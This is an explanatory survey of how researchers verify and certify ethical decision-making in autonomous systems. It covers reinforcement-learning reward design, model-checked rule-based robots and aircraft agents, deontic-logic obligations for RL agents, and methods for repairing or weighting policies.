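# Verifying, explaining and certifying learned ethical policies in autonomous systems

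## Why a learned ethical policy is hard to check

Machine ethics is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines should behave towards people and other machines. Most early systems used written rules, which researchers took from moral philosophy or a professional code, such as the rules of the air, and turned into logic a computer could apply. Since about 2020, a growing number of researchers have instead used rewards and penalties to train machines to behave acceptably. Anyone can read written rules before a machine goes into service, but training produces no such text, so a hospital, airline or regulator needs another way to find out how the machine will treat people.

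### Policies, rewards and weights

The usual training method is reinforcement learning (RL). An agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one (a penalty if the number is negative), and learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier history. A policy maps states to actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. A learned ethical policy is one trained to respect ethical requirements as well as to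 do its job.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot can take a short route to the ward that has a 10% chance of blocking a patient, or a route that takes two minutes longer and has a 1% chance. The hospital has set a duty to keep this chance at or below 5%. A programmer could write that duty as a rule that excludes any route above 5%, and a nurse could read the rule and agree or object.

An RL designer would more likely subtract 1 point for each minute of travel and a larger number, c, for each blocked patient. This reward does not include the 5% figure. The expected penalty is 0.10c for the short route and 0.01c plus 2 points for the extra time for the long route. The long route scores better only if 0.09c is more than 2, which means c must be above roughly 22. A perfectly trained robot therefore takes the short route every time and breaks the duty if c is 20, but keeps the duty if c is 25.

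When there are only two routes, a person can read the finished policy from a single line. A robot that steers by camera usually has a neural network as its policy. The network performs a long series of multiplications and additions using coefficients, called weights, that were adjusted during training, and no single weight represents patients or blocking.

Even a few learned numbers can be hard to interpret in ethical terms. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a 2019 experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues on the video game Pac-Man, where good conduct meant not eating the ghosts. An algorithm used demonstrations of good conduct to infer the rewards that would explain it. It produced four numbers, including −0.97059 for eating ghosts. This penalty discourages eating a ghost but doesn't forbid it, and whether Pac-Man spared the ghosts or went for points depended on a separate setting that balanced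 the two. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the learned numbers mix the game's own rewards with the intended moral penalties, which leaves no principled basis for classifying the behaviour as moral.

### What it means to check a system

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what people need from the system. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from their own work that passes verification but fails validation.

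The example is a smart home that follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, the good must outweigh the bad, and nothing bad may be the means to something good. In the example, a fire broke out after dark. The designers had assigned a value of +10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, which uses up resources. They expected the house to switch on the lights and evacuate everybody, since the total was +9. But people needed the lights to see their way out to safety, so a bad thing was the means to a good one. The principle therefore ruled out the plan, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

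The software had applied the principle exactly. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a stakeholder's signature on a set of explicit rules is not enough, since people can understand each rule and still miss what the rules imply together. The designers themselves had missed this implication, and the researchers behind the system could not agree on a satisfactory fix.

An explanation describes what caused a decision, while a justification gives the reasons that make the decision acceptable. For the delivery robot, an explanation might be that the short route had the higher estimated reward. A nurse who asks why the robot blocked a stretcher probably wants a justification, such as that it was carrying an urgent dose. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the only justification available for an agent trained on human feedback is the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

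Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. The body may draw on proofs, tests, or an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that regulation can be separate from verification, which would allow a variety of techniques. A certificate is only as good as the requirements it is based on. For example, any body that required only fidelity to the principle of double effect could have certified the smart home.

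### Four gaps

The most obvious difficulty is that a learned policy contains no written rules to inspect. Formal verification checks a mathematical description of a system against a specification written in logic, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* concludes that when software has learned its behaviour, verifiers first need a symbolic representation of what it has learned. Dennis and Fisher add that existing techniques still apply when a system learns explicit rules. For purely learned behaviour, they thought in 2024 that formal proof might not yet be possible, and suggested testing instead.

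Rule-based systems do not have this gap. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a rule-based agent called ETHAN. Its developers used model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a model, to verify that ETHAN picked a plan that breached a principle only when all the other plans were worse.

Testing usually can't cover every possible input because there are too many. Even a crude map of the delivery robot's surroundings, with 100 squares that are each free or occupied, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, so testers sample. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 simulated dilemmas for RL agents, and its software scores a policy by running it for 100 episodes by default. A policy with a 1% chance of breaking a norm in each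 episode has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a breach.

Samples of a policy's behaviour also cover only the conditions in which they were taken. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, one weakness of training on human feedback is that the agent's moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments. If a robot keeps learning in service, its old test results describe a policy it no longer uses. For this reason, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) says such systems will probably need some form of verification while they run. Rule-based systems have a milder form of this problem. They face just as many situations, but their ethical component often reasons over a short list of facts about them, so a model checker can check every combination of those facts.

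Checking is also hard because the specification and the network use different terms. The delivery robot's inputs are distances, pixels and wheel speeds, so words like "patient", "harm" and "privacy" in a specification refer to nothing in the network's input. MoralityGym avoids this problem because its agent observes a yes-or-no value for whether each character has come to harm, along with whether the character is a human, an animal or a robot. The simulator also reports every event that bears on a norm. A robot in a hospital corridor receives no such harm signal, so somebody has to build a detector, quite possibly another learned component, and the detector's mistakes become mistakes in the ethical decision.

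Rule-based systems have this gap too, although it is easy to overlook when there is a proof. ETHAN's candidate plans came labelled with the ethical principles they affected, so the proof covered the choice among plans but assumed the labels were correct. A shield is an explicit rule layer around a learned policy that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. It has the same limitation, because it can prevent harm only as reliably as the system detects that harm is near.

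Perfect detectors would still leave people in disagreement about what to specify. One MoralityGym scene makes this easy to see in numbers. A trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, or flip a switch so that three others die, or push a bystander onto the track, who dies alone. The designer ranks two norms, one against causing harm by a personal act such as a push and one against total harm, and the software computes

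score = (200 × M₁ + M₂) / 201

where M₁ and M₂ run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the policy respects the higher and the lower norm. For total harm the measure is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. If the norm against personal harm ranks first, flipping the switch scores 0.997 and pushing scores 0.004. Reverse the ranking and pushing scores 0.80, the best of the three, while flipping the switch drops to 0.40. Nothing about the agent has changed. Dennis and Fisher observe that many trolley problems have no generally agreed answer, and that slight changes in the presentation shift people's views considerably.

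A reward function is a kind of specification, so it is open to the same doubt. Knoks and Slavkovik examine an early example by Abel and colleagues in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The agent earns 1 point for baking in the state where baking is right and 3 for killing in the state where killing is right, and it can ask which state it is in. The optimal policy is to ask and then act on the answer, which in one of the two states means killing three people. The mathematics is correct, and a verifier who checked the agent against its reward function would find no fault.

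*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) states that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. This problem applies fully to rule-based systems too, as the smart home example showed.

Even the hospital's 5% limit is ambiguous, because the duty could apply to the average over all trips or to each trip. Suppose the robot picks the short route at random on 40% of its trips, which makes its average chance of blocking a patient 4.6%. The robot complies if the duty applies to the average, but it is in breach on those 40% of trips if the duty applies to each one.

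### How researchers build and evaluate such agents

A 2024 systematic review of reinforcement learning in machine ethics found that publications had increased since 2020, peaking in 2023, and that the trend was to train agents without a particular moral theory in mind. Many designs built ethics into the reward or training objective. Some added an ethical reward alongside the task reward. Others treated ethics as a constraint, sometimes penalizing breaches and sometimes also requiring the agent to behave well during training. A third group used several agents at once and equated ethical conduct with the benefit of the group, often through a fair division of resources.

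In the reviewed studies, agents learned the ethics of a developer, a user, an expert demonstrator or a human teammate, but most of the algorithms came with no explicit statement of whose ethics the agents learned. The reviewers warned against "anecdotal ethics", methods based on the developers' own moral sensitivities. They considered the systematic evaluation and benchmarking of ethical RL agents an open problem.

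Most of this still holds in newer surveys. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers both rule-based and learned systems, and the ongoing questions it lists include what "ethical" means, who should decide, and how to measure whether an agent consistently performs to the expected standard. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) credits several RL experiments with solid ethical foundations but notes that they used toy problems. There are larger studies in which language models choose among actions in text-based scenarios, but critics find their philosophical basis weak. Research on testing RL systems in general has become more active, and *Testing Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) reports that 57% of the papers it covers appeared in 2023 and 2024. Those papers concentrate on single agents, robustness and safety, and gaps remain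 even in those areas.

The clearest change since the 2024 review is in benchmarks. MoralityGym is a direct attempt to provide the evaluation tool that the reviewers found missing, and Rosen and colleagues report that standard safe RL methods showed key limitations on it. Its small grid worlds are still toy problems. On theory, Knoks and Slavkovik discuss recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who prove results about agents with several ethical rewards in a strict order of priority. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single moral reward because separate rewards can stand for separate moral reasons. But they object that the order never changes with the situation, whereas most philosophers would say that a promise can give way to saving a drowning child but may outweigh somebody's welfare on another occasion. MoralityGym also fixes the order within each scenario, since the designer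 ranks the norms in advance and the agent's score depends on that ranking.

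## Proving that a rule-based robot follows its ethical rules

People can write down a fixed order of priority among norms and a computer can check it, though such an order may be too simple for moral philosophy. Between about 2013 and 2019, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Alan Winfield, Marija Slavkovik, Matt Webster and Paul Bremner used such orderings to build robots and simulated aircraft, and proved facts about how these machines chose between actions. They had certification in mind, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster wrote in *Verifying autonomous systems* that methods for certifying autonomous systems were urgently needed. Their results are a useful standard for learned systems because they show how much can be proved when there are written rules to check.

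*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) credits the idea of a separate ethical component to Ronald Arkin, who designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. The governor stood between the robot's controller and its weapons. It checked each proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war, then looked for a rule of engagement that required the attack, and finally estimated the collateral damage. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral and its controller proposed to fire. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. A component that only blocks actions can't propose better ones, such as rescuing a person in danger.

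### A robot that simulates its options

In 2014, Winfield and colleagues published a robot design with a "consequence engine", which looks ahead before the robot acts. It works in four steps:

1. The engine intercepts the list of actions open to the robot before the controller picks one.
2. It simulates each action, using an internal model of the robot and its surroundings, including any people.
3. It scores the outcome for each person and for the robot: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.
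4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it passes on the actions with the least unsafe outcome for the human.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole. If the robot continues to its own target, the person falls in, which scores 10. If the robot moves into the person's path, they collide, which scores 4. The engine therefore picks the collision, although the robot normally avoids collisions.

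Winfield's team tested the design on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, and used other e-pucks to play the humans. With one "human" in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The code was difficult to verify because it combined ethics with route-finding in a single score for each action, a weighted sum of the robot's progress towards its target and the danger to everyone involved.

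### Turning the engine into something a model checker can search

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a small language they designed, which has two operations. One calls the simulator and attaches the predicted outcomes to each action. The other filters the actions through a priority list that puts humans before the robot. This filter adds up the harm scores for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total, then does the same for the robot with the remaining actions. The ordinary controller chooses whichever of the actions left brings the robot closest to its target. No benefit to the robot can therefore outweigh a harm to a person, whereas with the weighted sum that depended on the weights.

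Dennis and colleagues checked the 2015 engine with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent program itself. When events could go more than one way, AJPF goes back and tries each alternative. Its designers built it for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store information about the world as beliefs, long-term aims as desires and the aims they are currently pursuing as intentions. A BDI agent's rules determine what it does given those beliefs and aims. The engine was not a full BDI agent, but the researchers added beliefs that recorded its predictions and selected actions so that AJPF could test statements about them.

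A physical room has potentially infinite states, so the team first used a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, one robot and two people. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its target, but could not confirm that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. The team instead proved a weaker property for each person: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

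This property can hold even when people are often harmed. The team also used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that one person never fell into the hole while the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner near its target. Whenever both people were in danger, this left the hole between the robot and the second person, and the robot had no safe path. The property applies only when the robot has a safe path, so it still held.

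In a separate check, the researchers removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions. AJPF tried every combination of four outcomes for each action: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision and robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for one action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. The check showed that the engine selected an action it predicted would put the human in the hole only if every other action would do the same. It selected one that would put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would either do that too or harm the human. These results hold for any predictions of this kind, regardless of the room's layout.

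### Ranking plans for an unmanned aircraft

The group also used AJPF to check an agent for an unmanned aircraft. The researchers wrote the agent in ETHAN, a BDI programming language they had adapted so that agents choose among plans on ethical grounds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues set out an early version in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and presented the approach in a 2016 journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*.

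The agent's normal plans follow the Rules of the Air, and its designers assumed that these plans were ethical. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan left or its plan isn't working. The agent then requests new plans from an outside planner, which lists the ethical concerns each plan might breach. Each concern has a rank for the current phase of flight, and a higher number means a worse breach. The agent picks the plan whose worst breach has the lowest rank. If plans tie, it picks the one with the fewest breaches at that rank. If they are still tied, it compares their breaches at the next rank down.

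In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |
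| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |

The agent chooses the road. The field with people has the worst single breach, and the field with power lines ties with the road at rank 4 but adds a breach at rank 3. Adding up the ranks can give a different result. If the road were unavailable, the field with people would have the lower total, 7 against 10, but the agent would choose the field with power lines.

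The proofs used a different scenario. An aircraft approaches head-on and the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then suggests turning left, making an emergency landing or returning to base. AJPF explored every order in which the agent might try these plans. It confirmed that whenever the agent chose a plan that breached a concern, every untried plan breached a concern at least as serious. In the early version, Dennis and colleagues report that each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check and that the search covered 54 states. The 2016 article notes that the agent picks the most ethical available plan only "to the best of its beliefs".

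The agent's ranking doesn't account for how likely or severe a breach is. If the hospital delivery robot used it, a route with a 10% chance of blocking a patient would rank equally with a route with a 1% chance, because both breach the same concern. The researchers also wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario and left open how well the method would scale.

### Asimov's laws on a real robot

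In 2019 the group verified ethical software that had run on a physical robot. For *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used two NAO humanoid robots, one playing the human and the other following Asimov's three laws of robotics. The laws require a robot to protect humans from harm, including harm through inaction, to obey human orders, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers chose the laws because they are simple and well known, and didn't claim they were a viable code of ethics.

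The robot's ethical layer simulates the tasks that its controller proposes. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each sending the robot to a point on the human's path. A BDI program then picks a task, and a recorder logs the reasoning. The program first compares how far each task keeps the human from danger, then how close it brings the robot to an objective set by a human, and then how far it keeps the robot from danger. Thresholds prevent small differences from determining the choice. For example, two tasks that both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger count as equal on that measure.

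An earlier version of the robot combined these measures into a single number. Bremner and colleagues dropped this approach because it made decisions hard for people to understand, and because arbitrary numerical values can give a model checker a very large or infinite number of states to search. These problems are much greater for learned policies, which usually consist entirely of numerical calculations.

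The experiments used a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with one dangerous object and one safe one. Without an order, the robot avoided the dangerous object even though its goal was to go there, but it walked towards the object when the "human" ordered it to. When the "human" headed for danger, the robot intercepted it, even though this meant delaying an order in one experiment. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial for each experiment.

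For the proof, AJPF gave the BDI program every possible set of comparisons between tasks. On each law, one task could be better, the other could be better, or neither. With two tasks available, the check established three properties:

- The program never picks a task if the other task is better for the human.
- If it picks the task that is worse for carrying out an order, the other task puts the human in more danger.
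- If it picks the task that is more dangerous for the robot, the other task is worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

The model had 1,192 states, and each property took between 43 and 52 seconds to check on a desktop computer.

A third task made the search far larger. Two tasks form one pair, and three possible answers on each of three laws give 3³, or 27, combinations. Three tasks form three pairs and give 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations, which the program's other inputs multiply further. The researchers stopped the search after a week. Many of the combinations were impossible in practice, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is best in such a cycle, so the program picks none. When the researchers tried to prove that the robot always chooses a task, AJPF quickly found a counterexample of this kind.

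Bremner and colleagues then assumed that comparisons never form cycles. This allowed AJPF to finish the search, which covered 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours for each of the three properties. AJPF also confirmed that the program always settles on a task. The assumption is reasonable for physical distances, and the researchers gave informal proofs of it. They also suggested a monitor to detect any breach of it while the robot is in service.

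AJPF's proof covered choices among three tasks, but when the robot intercepted the "human", it compared five: going to either object or to one of three interception points. Bremner and colleagues considered the proof sufficient because the planner adds three tasks, but the program compares all five. The properties probably still hold, since the program compares tasks in pairs, but AJPF did not prove this. AJPF also checked an automatic translation of the Python code, and for full assurance the researchers recommended a tool that works on the Python itself. They believed their system was the first formally verified ethical robot, and noted that the scenario was a simple laboratory one.

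Other researchers have continued to apply model checking to machine ethics. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) tests a prototype that uses obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions.

### What the proofs leave open

These proofs cover the robot's decisions and take the information behind each decision as given. Bremner and colleagues aim to show that a robot acts for the right reasons, and they accept that nobody can show that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

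The simulation is one source of error. The NAO robot's model assumed that a human walks in a straight line to an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. The "human" also walked at half the robot's speed. A child who runs past the robot would break these assumptions, and the robot could then apply its rules correctly to a false prediction. Even in the laboratory, the robot misjudged travel times and met the "human" from the side instead of on its path. It still prevented the harm because it reconsidered its options about once a second. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the 2015 engine simulated only one action at a time, so it couldn't foresee that an action would leave it with only unethical options later.

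The experiments also avoided most of the perception problem. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, and the researchers specified which object was dangerous. A hospital robot would need detectors instead, and the proof would not cover their mistakes.

The researchers chose the ranking in every case. The 2015 engine ranked any harm to a human as worse than any harm to the robot, so the robot could not move slightly too close to a person even to save itself from destruction. It also treated an outcome as equally bad in every context. The thresholds in the 2019 robot are ethical choices too. In one experiment, Bremner and colleagues reduced the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre and added a rule that favoured a longer wait at the interception point. The robot then intercepted the "human" much closer to the dangerous object. The proof holds at either distance,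 so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Verifying ethics when people disagree

A more basic objection to this line of work is that many ethical dilemmas have no correct answer to verify against. Asimov's laws, for example, give a robot no way to choose between two people in danger when it can save only one. If people can't agree on what the robot should do, it is hard to see what a specification of ethical behaviour could contain.

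Dennis and Fisher propose checking two categories of property. A common alternative is to have the people affected rank their own values and approve the ranking, so that the system would be correct by construction and need no further verification. Dennis and Fisher reject this because the designers of their smart home applied the principle of double effect without fully understanding it.

Implementation properties concern whether a program applies its ethical theory correctly. A common one is that the program always chooses the least unethical option according to the theory, which can be true even if the theory is wrong. The proofs about Asimov's laws are of this kind, since they show that if the robot picks a task that breaks the third law, all the other tasks break the first or second.

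Designers use scenario properties to check whether they chose the right rules. They describe a situation, decide what the system ought to do, and verify that it does so. In Dennis and Fisher's example, a version of the aircraft's emergency landing, the designers ranked harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible sites were a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty public road and an empty field. The model checker went through the combinations of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

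Proving that a robot follows its rules works well for situations where people agree on what should happen, which may be most of the situations a robot meets. In contested situations, a proof can show which of two people the robot will save, but not that the choice is right.

Scenario properties also depend on someone thinking of the right scenario. For the smart home, the researchers tried to verify that the house always evacuated people during a fire, by day or night. They now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of having the lights on, rather than as a means to the evacuation. This changes only the description of the situation and keeps the principle of double effect. However, designers who adjust a description until it gives the expected answer need to test it on other scenarios, because they may have fitted it to one case.

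Implementation properties are difficult to apply to a learned policy, because it has no explicit ethical theory for a verifier to compare with its choices. Scenario properties need only a situation and an agreed response, so testers can use them even where a formal proof is infeasible. Dennis and Fisher also suggest a hybrid system that learns its users' values but stores them as explicit rules. As the rules change, the system could recheck them against standard scenarios and alert people if the users' preferences appeared to conflict with standard ethics.

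## Checking a learned policy against formal obligations

A verifier can also judge a learned policy by its consequences, without needing to know why the policy picks each action. A model checker can calculate these consequences from a model of the world. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) take this approach in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They write a duty in a logic of obligation, check whether an agent with given rewards would keep it, and adjust the policy if it wouldn't.

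Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The city is a small grid, and each move has a 70% chance of going the intended way. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point on each of the other squares, so its best policy is to take the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground. A designer could add a penalty for the playground and tune it until the drone stays away, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that this balancing can become more and more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply. They prefer a separate, readable duty to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%. They chose that figure for the experiment and recommend basing it on a risk analysis in practice.

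### What "ought" means for an agent that maximises reward

The duty is a formula in Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic (EAU), which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022:

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇ playground)]

The innermost part means "not (¬) eventually (◇) at the playground", and P≥0.75 requires this to hold with probability at least 0.75. Both are ordinary probabilistic temporal logic, which describes what happens. EAU adds the outer parts, where ⊗ means "ought", α is the agent, and "s-stit" is short for "strategically sees to it that".

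An agent sees to it that X, or ensures X, by taking an action if X is true in every future that the action leaves open. In the 2022 version of the logic, the agent ought to ensure X if every optimal action ensures X, where an optimal action is one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose an agent has two options. The first leads to another choice, between an outcome A worth 7 and a gamble worth 6.8 on average. The second is worth 7.5. The agent ought to take the second option, and therefore ought to ensure everything that option ensures.

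If A were worth 10, the agent would do best to take the first option and then choose A. Under the 2022 logic, the agent still had no obligation to bring about A, because obligations covered only the present action, and the agent could later choose the gamble. The 2024 version adds strategic obligations. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure X if X holds whenever the agent follows an optimal strategy from then on.

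This logic uses "ought" in an unusual sense, because the obligation comes from the rewards. If a drone's rewards favour the playground route, it ought to fly over the playground. A failed check therefore means that the designers' rewards don't give the drone the duty they intended. The check would be useful for the cake-baking agent discussed earlier, whose reward function made killing three people optimal. A designer who wrote down a duty not to kill would find the conflict before training.

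The logic can also express what an agent should do after it has failed. In another version of the drone example, the drone ought to reach a checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind pushes it north instead, it then ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check this by forcing the drone north and testing the second obligation from there.

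### How the checker decides

The checker takes an MDP, an initial state and a duty. It finds an optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. It then deletes every action that the policy doesn't take, which leaves a Markov chain, a model in which chance alone determines the next state. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, calculates the probability that the chain satisfies the formula and compares it with the limit. When several policies are optimal, the definition requires all of them to comply, but the software checks only one.

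To test the method on a larger model, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Their model had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than 3 million transitions. They checked 20 formulas about the pole's angle and the cart's position, none of which concerned ethics. For the seven formulas whose times they list, checking the obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Checking whether the agent had any strategy that would guarantee the same formula was true took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because the checker had to keep all the actions.

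In this procedure, the checker computes the optimal policy itself, so it never examines a trained network. However, Storm can also check an existing policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC does this for RL policies. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC looks up the policy's action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result applies to the policy as trained, and the tool saves time by leaving out states the policy never reaches.

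The hospital delivery robot shows why the difference matters. Suppose that the 5% duty applies to the average over all trips, and that the trained robot takes the short route 60% of the time. Its chance of blocking a patient is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064

which breaks the duty. If p is the share of trips on the short route, the robot complies when 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) is at most 0.05. This gives p ≤ 0.04/0.09, so the duty allows the short route on at most about 44% of trips.

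Suppose the designers set the penalty for each blocked patient at 25 points, which makes the long route optimal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's checker would confirm the obligation. But the trained robot would still break the duty by blocking a patient on 6.4% of trips, and only a check of the trained policy would reveal that it needs more training. With a penalty of 20 points, the optimal policy always takes the short route, so both checks fail and more training would make the robot worse.

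Storm can also calculate the best probability that any policy could achieve. For the delivery robot, the lowest possible chance of blocking a patient is 1%, so a hospital that demanded 0.5% would need a different route. For the drone, no policy can avoid the playground with a probability above 0.998.

### Changing a policy that fails

If a policy fails, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change its probability of picking each action and leave the rewards unchanged. They use the model to calculate two gradients. One gives the direction of change that most increases the probability of keeping the duty, and the other does the same for the expected reward. They tried three ways of using these gradients on the drone, whose highest possible expected reward was 142.

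Line search mixes the policy with the highest reward and the policy most likely to keep the duty, in steps of 1%. The mixtures kept the duty until they were about half and half. But the pure duty-keeping policy had the highest reward of those that complied, so mixing did not increase the reward. The average gradient method follows the mean of the two gradients and does not guarantee reaching the required probability. It raised the probability of avoiding the playground to almost 1, but the expected reward fell to slightly below 110.

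The alternating gradient method worked best. It follows the duty gradient while the drone's probability of avoiding the playground is below the required 75%, and the reward gradient when it is above. The probability eventually oscillated around 75%, and the expected reward rose to almost 120. Because of the oscillation, a designer would need to stop at a step where the probability is above 75%.

The delivery robot would be in a similar position. With a penalty of 20 points, the method would reduce the short route's share from 60% to about 44%, and then the reward gradient would push it back up. The robot would in effect choose its route at random before each trip. It would comply with the 5% limit on average, but a hospital that meant the limit to apply to each trip would still object. The robot's rewards would also still favour the short route, so further training on them could undo the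 repair.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested repair when the agent doesn't know the rewards in advance. They generated 24 random grids of 144 squares, each with 10 coins worth 5 points, and gave the agent a duty to avoid every coin with a probability above 0.75. A shield blocked actions that would break the duty while the agent explored. When the agent followed only the reward gradient, it never learned to avoid the coins, and its average probability of compliance without the shield would have been below 0.2. With the alternating method, the average was much higher but levelled out below 0.70. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a policy trained this way could run without the shield to save computation, but on these results many of the policies would then break the duty.

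### Making the ethical reward large enough

Another approach is to design the rewards so that an agent can't get the highest score by misbehaving. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved when this is possible. They use three rewards: R₀ for the agent's own task, R_N for norms, which is negative when the agent breaks one, and R_E for praiseworthy acts, which is positive. The agent learns from a single combination of them,

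R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

where w is the ethical weight. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible expected total for both R_N and R_E. The theorem requires that at least one such policy exists. If it does, and the MDP is finite, some weight is large enough to make every optimal policy ethical. Each of these policies also does as well on the agent's own task as any ethical policy can.

The proof eliminates unethical policies by increasing the weight w. A finite MDP has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If an unethical one has the highest combined score, increasing w eventually makes it score lower than an ethical one. Because the number of policies is finite, some value of w is large enough to eliminate every unethical one.

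The condition can fail when duties conflict. Suppose the delivery robot earns praise for delivering an urgent dose in time and a penalty for blocking patients. Only the short route gets the dose there in time, but the robot is less likely to block patients on the long route. No policy is best on both counts, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Rodriguez-Soto et al. illustrate the theorem with a game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, get past without throwing it at anyone, or push it into a bin. The ethical policy becomes the only optimal one when the weight w is above 0.7, and they suggest 0.71. The last column below applies 0.71 to their figures.

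| Policy | Own task | Norms | Praise | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | −2.43 |
| Respects the other agent but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| Puts garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.29 |

A basic RL algorithm did learn to use the bin. But the second policy scores only about 1% less than the best one, so an agent that stopped slightly short of the optimum might never use the bin. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, and there is usually no proof that a neural network has found one. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the guarantee for an agent whose policy approximates the optimal one "good enough". How close the approximation must be depends on the gap in score between the ethical policy and the next-best policy, which can be tiny.

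The delivery robot has the same problem. With a penalty of 25 points, it loses 2.25 points per trip on the long route and 2.5 on the short route. A robot that takes the short route 60% of the time loses 2.4 points on average. This is only 0.15 points worse than the optimum, equivalent to nine seconds of travel, but the robot breaks the duty. Raising the penalty to 100 points would help, because a robot within 0.15 points of the optimum could then take the short route on at most about 2% of trips, but somebody would still have to prove that the network was that close to the optimum.

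Very large weights can also interfere with the agent's own task. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, found that weights of 5 or more reduced agents' returns on that task while barely improving their ethical returns. They also acknowledge that the earlier guarantees assume that agents observe everything and learn optimal policies, which severely limits the size of the problems the guarantees can cover.

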